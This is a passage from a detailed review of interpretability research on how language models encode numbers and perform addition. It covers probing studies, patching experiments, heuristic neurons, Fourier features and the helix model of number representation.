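| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Runs of numbers swapped with those from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The spikes remained after all these changes. Even random replacement keeps the overall frequencies, and Fu and colleagues conclude that those frequencies alone are enough to produce the spikes.

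The readability of a number's digits also depends on the surrounding words and nearby numbers. The words carry some information about the last digit because, for example, "about 200" is a common phrase and "about 203" is not. Swapping the numbers between documents removes this link, and kappa falls to 28.8. Kappa rises from 45.0 to 77.2 as more nearby numbers become accessible.

Both the spikes and the probe scores rose smoothly during training on ordinary text, without the sudden improvement seen in grokking. Readable digits may also help a model learn to add. In further training on six- and nine-digit sums, a network that had learned from ordinary text improved much faster than one that had learned from random numbers. But the second network also lacked everything else a model can learn about numbers from text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readable digits.

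### Training on addition alone

Transformers can develop readable digits without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, and the result depended on how the tokenizer split numbers.

In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. For 123,456 + 200,789, the network has to add 456 and 789, write 245 and carry the 1 from 1,245. In general, each token of the answer is

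*c* = (*a* + *b* + carry) mod 1000

This is modular addition, the task on which small networks learn to represent numbers as points on circles. An arrangement that separates remainders modulo 1,000 can also separate last digits, because 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. All the networks trained this way developed clear spikes, and the probes were nearly perfect at periods 2, 5 and 10.

In another version, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token and no sum wrapped round. The networks' embeddings varied with the random starting point and the training method, and the probes stayed near chance. One of these networks still learned to add pairs it had not seen. Like OLMo 2 32B, it suggests that addition does not require decimal circles in the embeddings.

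The remainders that probes can read also depend on the number base. Networks trained on six-digit sums in base 15 developed readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15, instead of the 2, 5 and 10 seen in base 10. In base 16, the probes found no such remainders. The researchers think this is because 10 and 15 are products of different primes, which lets a network split the problem into smaller ones, while 16 is a power of 2.

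Llama 3 has the same three-digit tokens and trained on both ordinary text and sums, so either route could have produced its digit circles.

### From a readable number to a computation

Suppose a probe reads the last digit of 36 from a model's vectors. Several further claims lie between that result and the conclusion that the model uses the digit to add 36 and 59, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

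| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The vector contains the digit | A probe that works on unseen numbers and fails on shuffled labels |
| The model uses the vector at that position | Patching the whole vector changes the answer |
| The model uses the digit in the form the probe found | Changing only the probe's directions changes the answer as predicted |
| Those directions carry most of what the model uses | Patching only those directions has nearly the full effect |
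| The model adds with them | An account of how heads and neurons combine the two numbers, which predicts the sum after a change to either |

A probe can read information from a vector even when changing that vector has little effect on the model's answer. Zhu and colleagues could read the value of the first number at every later token in the prompt. But when they patched the vectors at the ordinary words in four-digit additions, Mistral 7B's answers hardly changed. Patching a digit's own vector did change them. In 5678 + 1234, replacing the vector for the 5 with one for a 9 changed the model's answer from 6,912 to 10,912, the correct answer to 9678 + 1234.

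For the third claim, Levy and Geva edited the digit circles in Llama 3 8B. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. This should change the digit by 5, so moving the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced the exact number predicted 10% of the time for the tens digit and 15% for the other two, and about half of the answers were close to it. A comparable edit along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time.

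The circles therefore have some influence on the answer, but most of the edits did not have the predicted effect. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold the number in other forms, or that some information had already moved elsewhere in the model before layer 3, where they made the edits. Because adding 0 only requires the model to repeat a number, the experiment tests whether the model uses the circles but not whether it combines two of them.

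Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on the size line. Pushing the vectors of Mistral 7B towards larger values in layers 14 to 19 made its answer larger 73% of the time. This shows that the direction affects the answer, but predicting that an answer will be larger is much less demanding than predicting that it will be 325.

Probing alone cannot establish the last claim in the table. For the small networks that learned modular addition, the evidence came from ablations and from replacing neurons with formulas. For pretrained models, it has to come from studies of individual neurons and of the helix, a shape that combines the size line with several circles.

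### A number frame shared by text and images

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most studies on the third and fourth claims. It tests whether a model represents 52 the same way for 17 + 35 as for 91 − 39, and the same way for a typed problem as for a picture of one. The experiments used the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 12B, which accepts text and images, and problems with numbers and answers from 0 to 99.

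The researchers used distributed alignment search, without assuming in advance that the number would lie on a line or a circle. This method learns a small set of directions. It takes the model's vectors for two problems, swaps only their positions along those directions, and adjusts the directions to make the model write the other problem's answer. For each of the four kinds of problem, the researchers found 22 directions, out of 3,840 dimensions, at layer 43 of 48. Swapping along these directions made the model write the other problem's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

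The directions for text and images differed. When the researchers used the directions from typed problems on pictures of problems with the same operation, or vice versa, they recovered only 53.2% of the effect on average across addition and subtraction. Rotating one set to match the other and rescaling it raised this to 91.4%, while a random rotation recovered almost nothing. The model thus arranges numbers in the same pattern for both formats but orients the pattern differently.

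Such a match could arise because the model is about to write the same digit. To rule this out, Juan and colleagues split the 22 directions into nine that affect the scores of the ten digits and 13 that have no direct effect on them. (Nine are enough because only the differences between the ten scores matter.) After alignment on 80 of the numbers, the 13 directions still identified the other 20 correctly 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

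Gemma writes 52 as a 5 followed by a 2, and the hidden directions affect the second digit. The researchers combined the nine visible directions from a problem whose answer was 52 with the 13 hidden ones from a problem whose answer was 57. In 69.2% of such cases, the model wrote the answer that matched the hidden directions, which is 57 in this example. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the shared first digit, and the hidden directions determined the model's top choice for the second digit 77.6% of the time. The model therefore has information about the whole answer before it writes the first digit. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B showed the same delayed effect, although swapping its directions produced the complete other answer in only 30% to 40% of cases.

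The study also tested how much of the effect depends on circles. The 11 directions that best matched the Fourier pattern recovered about 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but the best 11 in Gemma 4 12B recovered about 23%. Both models have visible circles, but Llama relies on them much more than Gemma does at that point, so a finding about circles in one model needs a new causal test in another.

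These experiments concern the answer after the model has largely formed it, since probes could already read the result well from around layer 35. The hidden directions are also not specific to arithmetic. When the researchers asked Gemma only to repeat a number such as 43, its vector fitted much the same pattern. A model could therefore hold 52 in this form whether it had retrieved the number from memory or calculated it.

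## Neurons that each apply a partial rule

Probing doesn't show which parts of a model do the adding, but patching can narrow the search, first to groups of layers and then to individual neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons that matter most for arithmetic each seem to apply a partial rule, but researchers disagree about whether these rules are separate or parts of a single method.

### Where the answer first appears

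In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced how a model gets from an arithmetic question to its answer, mainly in GPT-J. They used questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", with numbers and answers up to 300. For each pair of questions that differed only in their numbers, they patched the output of each attention layer and each MLP from one question into the other. Patching had a large effect in three places: the first MLP at the positions of the two numbers, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last position.

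A component with a large effect could be carrying either the operands or the result. To tell which, the researchers repeated the test with pairs of problems that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries the operands should still disturb the model, but patching one that carries only the result should change almost nothing. The late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. Attention thus appears to deliver the operands, and the late MLPs to produce the result. The late MLPs' share also fell sharply in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic.

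GPT-J relies on different MLPs to recall facts. When it completed statements such as which country Paris is the capital of, the most important MLPs were early ones at the position of the subject, and the late MLPs' share was only 4.2%. Of the 400 neurons in layer 19 with the largest effect on arithmetic, 9% to 10% were also among the top 400 for facts, the overlap expected by chance.

This counts against the simplest version of recall, in which a model completes "36+59=" the same way it completes "The capital of France is". It doesn't rule out stored sums, because looking up a sum requires both numbers, and the model seems to bring them together only at the last position. A lookup would probably have to happen there too.

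### Two hundred neurons in each layer

Nikankin and colleagues extended the search to single neurons in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their most detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, on four-token prompts with operands up to 300 and no solved examples. The circuit they found in this model has a faithfulness of 0.96 and includes all the MLPs but very few attention heads. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division. One in layer 16 copies the first number to the last position, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. Multiplication needs 20 heads to reach a faithfulness of 0.90.

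Probes could decode the answer only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers concentrated on the MLPs from that layer to the end of the model. They patched each neuron separately and ranked the neurons by effect. They kept only the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and set the rest to their average values. The circuit still reproduced most of the model's behaviour.

Over 16 layers, this makes 3,200 neurons for each operator. On average, two operators share 54% of the neurons in their combined sets. There are 90,601 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300, so the model can't be using a separate neuron for each sum.

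### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers plotted its activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Many grids contained clear stripes or blocks. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and the vector it adds to the residual stream raises the scores of those numbers. The prompt "226-68=" therefore activates it, which slightly raises the scores of 158 and nearby numbers.

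The researchers sorted the patterns into five types:

| Type of rule | When it applies | Example in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies between two limits | Active for sums in and around the 250s; favours 254, 255 and 253 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder after division | Active when a subtraction gives a multiple of 8; favours 192, 384 and 288 |
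| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Active for sums with a 6 in the tens place; favours 164, 163 and 464 |
| Equal operands | Both operands are the same | Active for subtractions such as 68 − 68; favours 0 |
| Several results | The result of a division is one of two to four numbers | Favours 4, 5 and 7 |

A few such rules can single out one answer. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 each get points from the first two neurons, but only 158 also gets one from the third. In the real model, the contributions vary in size and come from many more neurons, so the model can still produce the right answer if some of those neurons are removed.

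A neuron can detect that the result lies between 150 and 180 from the rough sizes of the two numbers, even if the model hasn't yet computed the result. It only has to become active when the first number is larger than the second by about 165, and the model's approximate encoding of size could supply that information.

Nikankin and colleagues call a rule *direct* if it depends on both operands and the neuron's vector promotes the matching answers. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 applies a direct rule. An *indirect* rule depends on a single operand, and the neuron's vector often doesn't promote any sensible set of answers. One neuron in layer 16 is active when an operand is below 100, but the numbers it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322. It probably passes information about the operand to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

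The first MLP may provide the inputs to both kinds. Some of its neurons are active for numbers above 100, for numbers near 17 or 170, or for numbers that end in 8.

### Matching neurons to rules

To classify thousands of neurons, the researchers automated the comparison. If a rule covers *k* of the possible prompts, the program takes the *k* prompts on which the neuron is most active and calculates

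score = (number of those prompts that fit the rule) / *k*

For a direct rule, the test first multiplies the neuron's activation by the score that the neuron's vector gives to the correct answer. A neuron matches a rule if the result is at least 0.6, and it can match several rules. Of the top 3,200 neurons for each operator, 91% matched at least one rule.

The threshold of 0.6 is much stricter for some rules than for others. If a neuron's activity were unrelated to a rule, the prompts that activate it most would fit the rule about as often as any others. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on that rule, and a weak association with even first numbers would be enough to pass. Only about a tenth of prompts have a first number ending in 8, so the threshold for that rule is about six times the chance level.

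The program also tests many rules on each neuron. The remainder rules alone include 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each quantity they apply to. No independent list of correct matches exists, so the researchers chose the threshold by estimating by hand how many matches were false and how many were missed.

Even a good match can be approximate. The table matches one neuron to "multiple of 8", but the ten numbers that neuron favours most are all multiples of 16. The 91% is therefore evidence that most of these neurons have a recognisable pattern, but not that the named rules fully describe what they do.

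### What happens without the rules

A better test of the labels is whether they predict which problems the model will get wrong when it loses certain neurons. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule at a time to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which it had solved before. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the rule, and usually fell less on the others.

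The labels thus have some predictive power, but the model still solved most of the affected problems. The researchers say this is because some neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their rule, and because each problem also activates neurons for other rules, which continue to support the right answer.

In a second experiment, they listed the rules that each problem fits and removed the neurons that best match those rules. In all four models, this reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons that match other rules.

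The comparison is a less demanding test than it seems, because neurons for rules that a problem doesn't fit should be mostly inactive on that problem. Removing them should therefore do little harm however the model works. The experiment shows that the labels identify neurons the model needs for a given problem, but it doesn't test whether those neurons work independently.

### Mistakes and training

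Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B gets arithmetic problems wrong because too few of its partial rules apply to them. They compared 50 problems the model had solved with 50 it had got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong had more neurons whose rules applied, but those neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller. This only partly explains the errors, because the model's choice also depends on how much support the best wrong answer receives, which the researchers did not measure.

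They also studied when the rules appear during training, using Pythia-6.9B because its developers released snapshots from throughout its 143,000 training steps. They examined the model every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the first snapshot that did arithmetic reasonably well. The final set of rule neurons formed gradually. At each snapshot, an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution came from neurons that would keep their rule to the end of training. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

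This looks quite different from what happened in the small networks that learned modular addition, where a general procedure replaced memorised answers. But step 23,000 is 16% of the way through training, so an earlier mechanism could have formed and disappeared before then.

Pythia is also poor at arithmetic. With operands up to 300, even the finished model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama 3 8B. The researchers tested each snapshot on problems it could solve, so their results describe how a weak model reaches its correct answers. They provide little evidence about how a model that adds reliably learned to do so.

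### Separate rules or parts of one method

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". They add on the project page that the training results make a separate, algorithmic mechanism unlikely.

The evidence against plain memorisation in Llama 3 8B is fairly strong. The important neurons respond to wide ranges of problems, and removing the neurons for a rule lowers accuracy most on problems that fit that rule. Neither result would obviously occur if the model only recalled stored sums. However, the researchers describe the rules as memorised, so their account falls between recall and computation.

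The case against an algorithm is weaker. The model makes mistakes, but a sound procedure with imprecise inputs would make them too. Its neurons appear to apply unrelated rules, but single neurons in the small networks also favour sets of answers, even though the network as a whole follows a general procedure. To establish that the rules are unrelated, researchers would have to show that the neurons aren't coordinated, and neither ablation experiment does this.

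The names of the rules could obscure such coordination. A neuron that is active for even results could be applying a rule about even numbers or be one part of a circuit that computes the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types by what people can recognise, and that a method without this bias would be better.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue for the second interpretation. They grouped the MLP neurons of several models by whether their activity best distinguishes additions in the units, tens or hundreds place. They then patched one group at a time, copying its activations from one three-digit sum into another, using only sums without carries. For example, copying the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, patching produced exactly the predicted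 number in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

The researchers then looked at the most selective neurons in each group and found familiar rules that fit the group's digit. For example, the hundreds group had a neuron for results from 900 to 999, and the units group had one for even results. The researchers suggest that the rules may partly be fragments of circuits that each produce one digit. However, they inspected only a small number of neurons by eye, and the groups, which together include about 60% of the neurons in each layer, are far less selective than the sets of 200 neurons.

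Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) instead describe the neurons as waves in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They replaced the inputs of 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J with formulas that combine a straight line with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With all other neurons set to their averages, the model performed about 75% as well with the formulas as with the real inputs. A neuron for even results can be described equally well as a wave of period 2.

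Neurons that fit both descriptions, computation and recall, can't show which one a model uses. That depends on whether the neurons together perform a single calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) argues that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B do.

### Changing one digit of the answer

Most of these ablations can make a model fail, but they don't predict which wrong answer it will give. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried to predict these wrong answers for Llama 3 8B adding numbers below 1,000. They selected the 320 neurons with the largest effect from layers 16 to 31. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons had no effect.

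They first tried to sort these neurons with the 0.6 test, using only rules about a single digit of the result, and 66 of the 320 matched. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 91%, which covered many more kinds of rule, but it suggests that strong activity on matching problems doesn't reliably show which neurons carry information about a digit.

The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from the activations of all 320 neurons. It was right more than 90% of the time, and they used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To change the model's answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they set the top 50 neurons for a final 6 to zero and the top 50 for a final 7 to their average values on sums that end in 7.

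This succeeded in 81.4% of cases for the last digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. For the hundreds digit it succeeded in only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons. When the model got the last digit wrong, pushing it towards the right digit corrected 213 of 388 answers, but the researchers had to supply the right digit.

Changing a final 0 to a 1 worked 98.6% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9%. On a circle of digits where 9 is next to 0, changes to a neighbouring digit succeeded in 96% of cases on average, and changes to the opposite digit in 62%. If each digit had its own unrelated rule, there would be no reason to expect this pattern. Du and colleagues suspect a link to circular representations of numbers, but the pattern could also reflect closeness in size, since 249 is next to 250.

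Both patching experiments show that the model can change one digit of its answer, often without changing the others, which is hard to explain if it handles 136 as a single stored item throughout. But many of the neurons are in late layers, where probes can already read the answer; Du and colleagues' example neurons are in layers 28 and 30. Changing these neurons may alter how the model writes out a result it has already computed or recalled.

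### Symbols, word problems and code

If a model stored sums as pieces of text, it might need different neurons for "36+59=" and for a word problem with the same numbers. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The format affected performance, with Llama 3 8B solving 75.4% of a set of multiplications written as symbols, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems.

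The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each format, using problems the model had solved. The three lists overlapped most when they contained 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap shrank as the lists grew longer, so the most important neurons are more likely to be shared by all formats than lower-ranked ones.

Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged the model's arithmetic in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved nearly all of the model's addition and subtraction, as long as roughly 100 to 500 neurons were kept per layer. This test left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the process.

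Next, the researchers took problems that the model solved as code or word problems but not as symbols. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the answers for addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% for multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. The successful run had already reached the right answer, and these neurons raise that answer's score, so copying their activations may simply copy the answer. The result is good evidence that the neurons carry an answer in the same form whatever the format of the question, but weaker evidence about how the model reached that answer or why it failed.

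The study also applied the 0.6 test to the shared neurons in each format. If the rule names capture what a neuron does, they should stay the same when only the wording changes. In Llama 3 8B, the types of rule that a neuron matched in two formats overlapped by 75% on average, well above chance, but only 30.6% of the neurons matched exactly the same types in all three formats. Many shared neurons matched no rule, including 190 of the 784 for addition and 344 of the 768 for division.

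## Addition as rotation in pretrained models

The neurons that matter for arithmetic respond to patterns such as even results or results ending in 8, and a few waves can also describe those patterns. If the waves are part of one calculation, a language model might add as the small networks do, by turning each number into angles and adding the angles. Researchers have looked for this kind of addition in a version of GPT-2 they trained on sums and in larger models without such training.

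### Size from some layers, remainders from others

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They used 27,400 sums of numbers up to 260, in phrasings such as "Put together 15 and 93". The model then answered 99.74% of a separate set of test sums correctly.

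The researchers applied the model's final scoring step after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. They also scored the output of each attention and MLP layer separately. Some favoured all numbers near the right answer, while others favoured all numbers that leave the same remainder as the right answer when divided by a number such as 2. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers.

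A layer's scores for the numbers from 0 to 520 can be written as a sum of waves. A wave with a long period changes slowly from one number to the next, so it can raise the scores of numbers around 108 but gives 107 and 108 almost the same score. A wave with a period of 2 gives those two numbers different scores but gives 8 and 108 the same one. When researchers kept only the period-2 wave, the model's answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. When they kept only the wave with a period of 520, the answers clustered around the right number but matched it less than 4% of the time.

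They then removed groups of waves from the layers' outputs and measured accuracy on the test sums:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods (above about 10) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods (about 10 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the MLPs' long waves produced errors of 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Removing the attention layers' short waves produced errors smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly compute its remainders. These roles overlap, however. Removing the MLPs' short waves has little effect while attention's are in place, but once attention's are gone, removing the MLPs' as well lowers accuracy from 78.4% to 27.1%.

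### The role of pretraining and fine-tuning

The same network learned differently when it started from random weights and trained only on sums. It reached 94.44% accuracy. Its scores contained no strong short waves, and all its answers were within 2 of the right number. It had apparently learned to estimate the sum without working out remainders.

GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) did much worse when trained from random weights, reaching 53.95% accuracy. When the researchers gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five training runs. They attribute this to the Fourier features in those embeddings. But the embeddings also encode size and much else, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the Fourier features. Fu and colleagues later showed that a spike in the Fourier spectrum doesn't guarantee that a number's remainders can be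 read from its embedding.

A more serious objection is that fine-tuning may have created the mechanism. The model went through its training sums 50 times, which is more like how the small networks were trained than like reading ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 without fine-tuning, giving them four solved examples in the prompt. The layers' scores contained the same short waves. Of the wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. This fits the account, but partial rules that handle the last digit separately would cause similar errors. The strongest evidence, from the removal experiments, is for the fine-tuned model.

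### Numbers as a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark avoided the objection by studying three models without fine-tuning them. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with a short instruction before each sum. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Every number and answer is a single token in all three models.

They proposed that the vector at a number's position follows a formula:

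*h*(*a*) = *C* × *B*(*a*)

*B*(*a*) = [ *a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100) ]

*B*(*a*) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number *a*. The matrix *C* assigns each value a direction in the model's vector space. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted *C* separately for each layer. With one circle and one linear term, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, like the thread of a screw. Here four circles share the linear term, so the researchers call the shape a generalised helix.

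If a model added with this helix, it would add the linear terms and the four angles separately. For 36 + 59, the calculation would be:

| Term | 36 | 59 | Total | What the total gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 36 | 59 | 95 | The size of the answer |
| Circle, *T* = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| Circle, *T* = 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Circle, *T* = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
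| Circle, *T* = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, and only the linear term separates them.

The linear term alone would be enough for addition if the model represented it precisely. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, which followed it closely (R² = 0.997). They then added numbers by adding their positions on the line. This gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. They suggest that the circles make the model less sensitive to small errors in size.

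The researchers chose the helix's periods partly by judgement. Fourier analysis of GPT-J's number vectors showed spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10, but the spike at 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. They included a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The case for the helix therefore depends on evidence that the model uses it.

### Patching in the formula

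Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by activation patching. If the vector for 36 replaces the one for 21 in "21+59=", the score of 95 should rise. They measured the rise as

*LD* = score of 95 after the patch − score of 95 before it

and averaged it over 100 pairs of prompts. They then repeated the test with a vector calculated from the helix formula in place of the real one. If the score rises nearly as much, the formula preserves most of what the model uses.

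They compared the helix with three other approximations. One kept the nine directions along which the number vectors vary most, which principal component analysis (PCA) identifies. The others were the circles without the linear term, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the rise from patching in GPT-J's whole vector, and the percentage of that rise that each approximation achieved, at the layer where each method worked best:

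| Task | Rise from whole vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 for *x* | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

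For addition, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for PCA, even though PCA uses measurements from the real vector and the helix is calculated from the number alone. Most of the effect comes from the circles, since leaving out the linear term lowered the increase only from 7.21 to 6.83.

The formula also doesn't fit just any data. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on the other 20%, while one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had almost no effect. Removing the helix directions from GPT-J's vectors did about as much damage as removing the vectors entirely. The helix also outperformed the other approximations in Pythia and Llama.

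The helix did worse than PCA on division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for *x*. The result for solving for *x* is the most surprising, because the model only has to repeat the number. The helix evidently leaves out information in the number vectors that is useful even when there is nothing to calculate.

There is good causal evidence that these models read the numbers in addition problems largely from a helix, but it doesn't yet show whether they compute the sum or recall it. A model that looked up 36 + 59 in a table of stored sums would also have to identify 36 and 59, and it could do so from a helix.

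### Four steps in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that all three models then add with the Clock algorithm. They worked out the details in GPT-J, whose MLPs are simpler than Llama's. Its 28 layers are numbered from 0 to 27:

| Step | Components | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Embed | Early layers, at the two numbers' positions | Represent *a* and *b* as helices |
| Move | A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14 | Copy both helices to the last position |
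| Add | MLPs in layers 14–18, with some help from attention | Form the helix of *a* + *b* |
| Read out | MLPs in layers 19–27 and a few heads | Raise the score of the answer |

The patching tests above support the first step. For the second, the researchers found that 20 of the model's 448 attention heads account for 83.9% of the effect of patching every head. They then replaced the outputs of these 20 heads with fitted helices, using only the helices of *a* and *b* for eleven heads, only the helix of *a* + *b* for five, and all three helices for the other four. This preserved almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect. The second step has causal support too, although the four heads that used all three helices, in layers 15 to 18, may also help form the sum.

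The five heads that pass on the answer are mostly in layers 24 to 26. They read from the last position itself, where earlier MLPs have produced the sum. If GPT-2 has similar heads, the attention layers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment may have been passing on remainders that MLPs had computed.

Kantamneni and Tegmark separated the third step from the fourth using path patching, which measures how much a component directly raises the answer's score, excluding its effect through later components. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 act mostly through later components, and their outputs fit the helix of *a* + *b* better with each layer. From layer 19 onwards, the fit gets worse and the direct effect on the answer grows.

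Individual neurons show the same change. The researchers described each important neuron's input as

*N*(*a*, *b*) = Σ [ *c*ₜ*t* + Σ *c*_{T,t} cos(2π(*t* − *d*_{T,t})/*T*) ]

The outer sum covers *t* = *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and the inner sum covers the four periods. The fitted constants *c* set the strength of each term, and *d* sets where each wave peaks. The terms for *a* and *b* dominate in layers 14 to 18, and the terms for *a* + *b* dominate from layer 19 onward. These formulas performed about 75% as well as the real inputs when the researchers put them into the model.

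Causal evidence partly supports the readout step, since the late MLPs raise the answer's score and their neurons still work reasonably well with wave-shaped inputs. The evidence for the addition step is weaker. Patching shows that the MLPs matter, but the researchers inferred from good fits that the MLPs rotate one helix by the other. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities behind the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate that calculation and write that "we do not know the exact mechanism".

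A good fit to the helix of *a* + *b* doesn't establish that the model adds by rotation, because a model that represents numbers as helices may represent 95 that way however it arrived at 95. The waves in the neurons' inputs don't establish it either, since they also fit a collection of partial rules. The tests here replaced the whole helix at once. A stricter test would turn only one circle of one number, for example by moving the last digit of 36 from 6 to 8, and check whether the matching circle of the sum turned by the same angle.

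### Why the answers are often off by 10

GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A forgotten carry would make the answer 10 too low, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether these errors were more common when the last digits added to 10 or more. They found no significant difference, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the main cause.

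They suggest instead that the error comes from the readout. The model's final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above and below the answer also score highly. The scores also tend to decrease as the numbers get larger, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

The geometry of the helix makes such errors likely. Suppose the answer is 95, and each candidate's score is the sum of the cosines of its angles from 95 on the four circles, weighted equally. Then 95 scores 4, while 85 and 105 score 3.81 because they differ from it only on the circle with a period of 100. 94 and 96 score 1.12. A little noise could therefore turn 95 into 85 much more easily than into 94.

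### How well the account fits other models

Llama 3.1 8B is the most accurate of the three models, but the account fits it least well. Helices work for representing its operands, but the helix of *a* + *b* recovers less of the effect at the last position than in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs multiply two sets of inputs.

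Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later retested the geometry in the same three models in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They examined vectors at the equals sign during addition and multiplication of numbers below 100, and compared several shapes for each of 108 quantities, such as the sum, its digits and the carry. Whenever one shape was clearly best, it was either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus, which combines two circles. The plain helix they tested had only one circle, so the result refines Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula more than it contradicts it.

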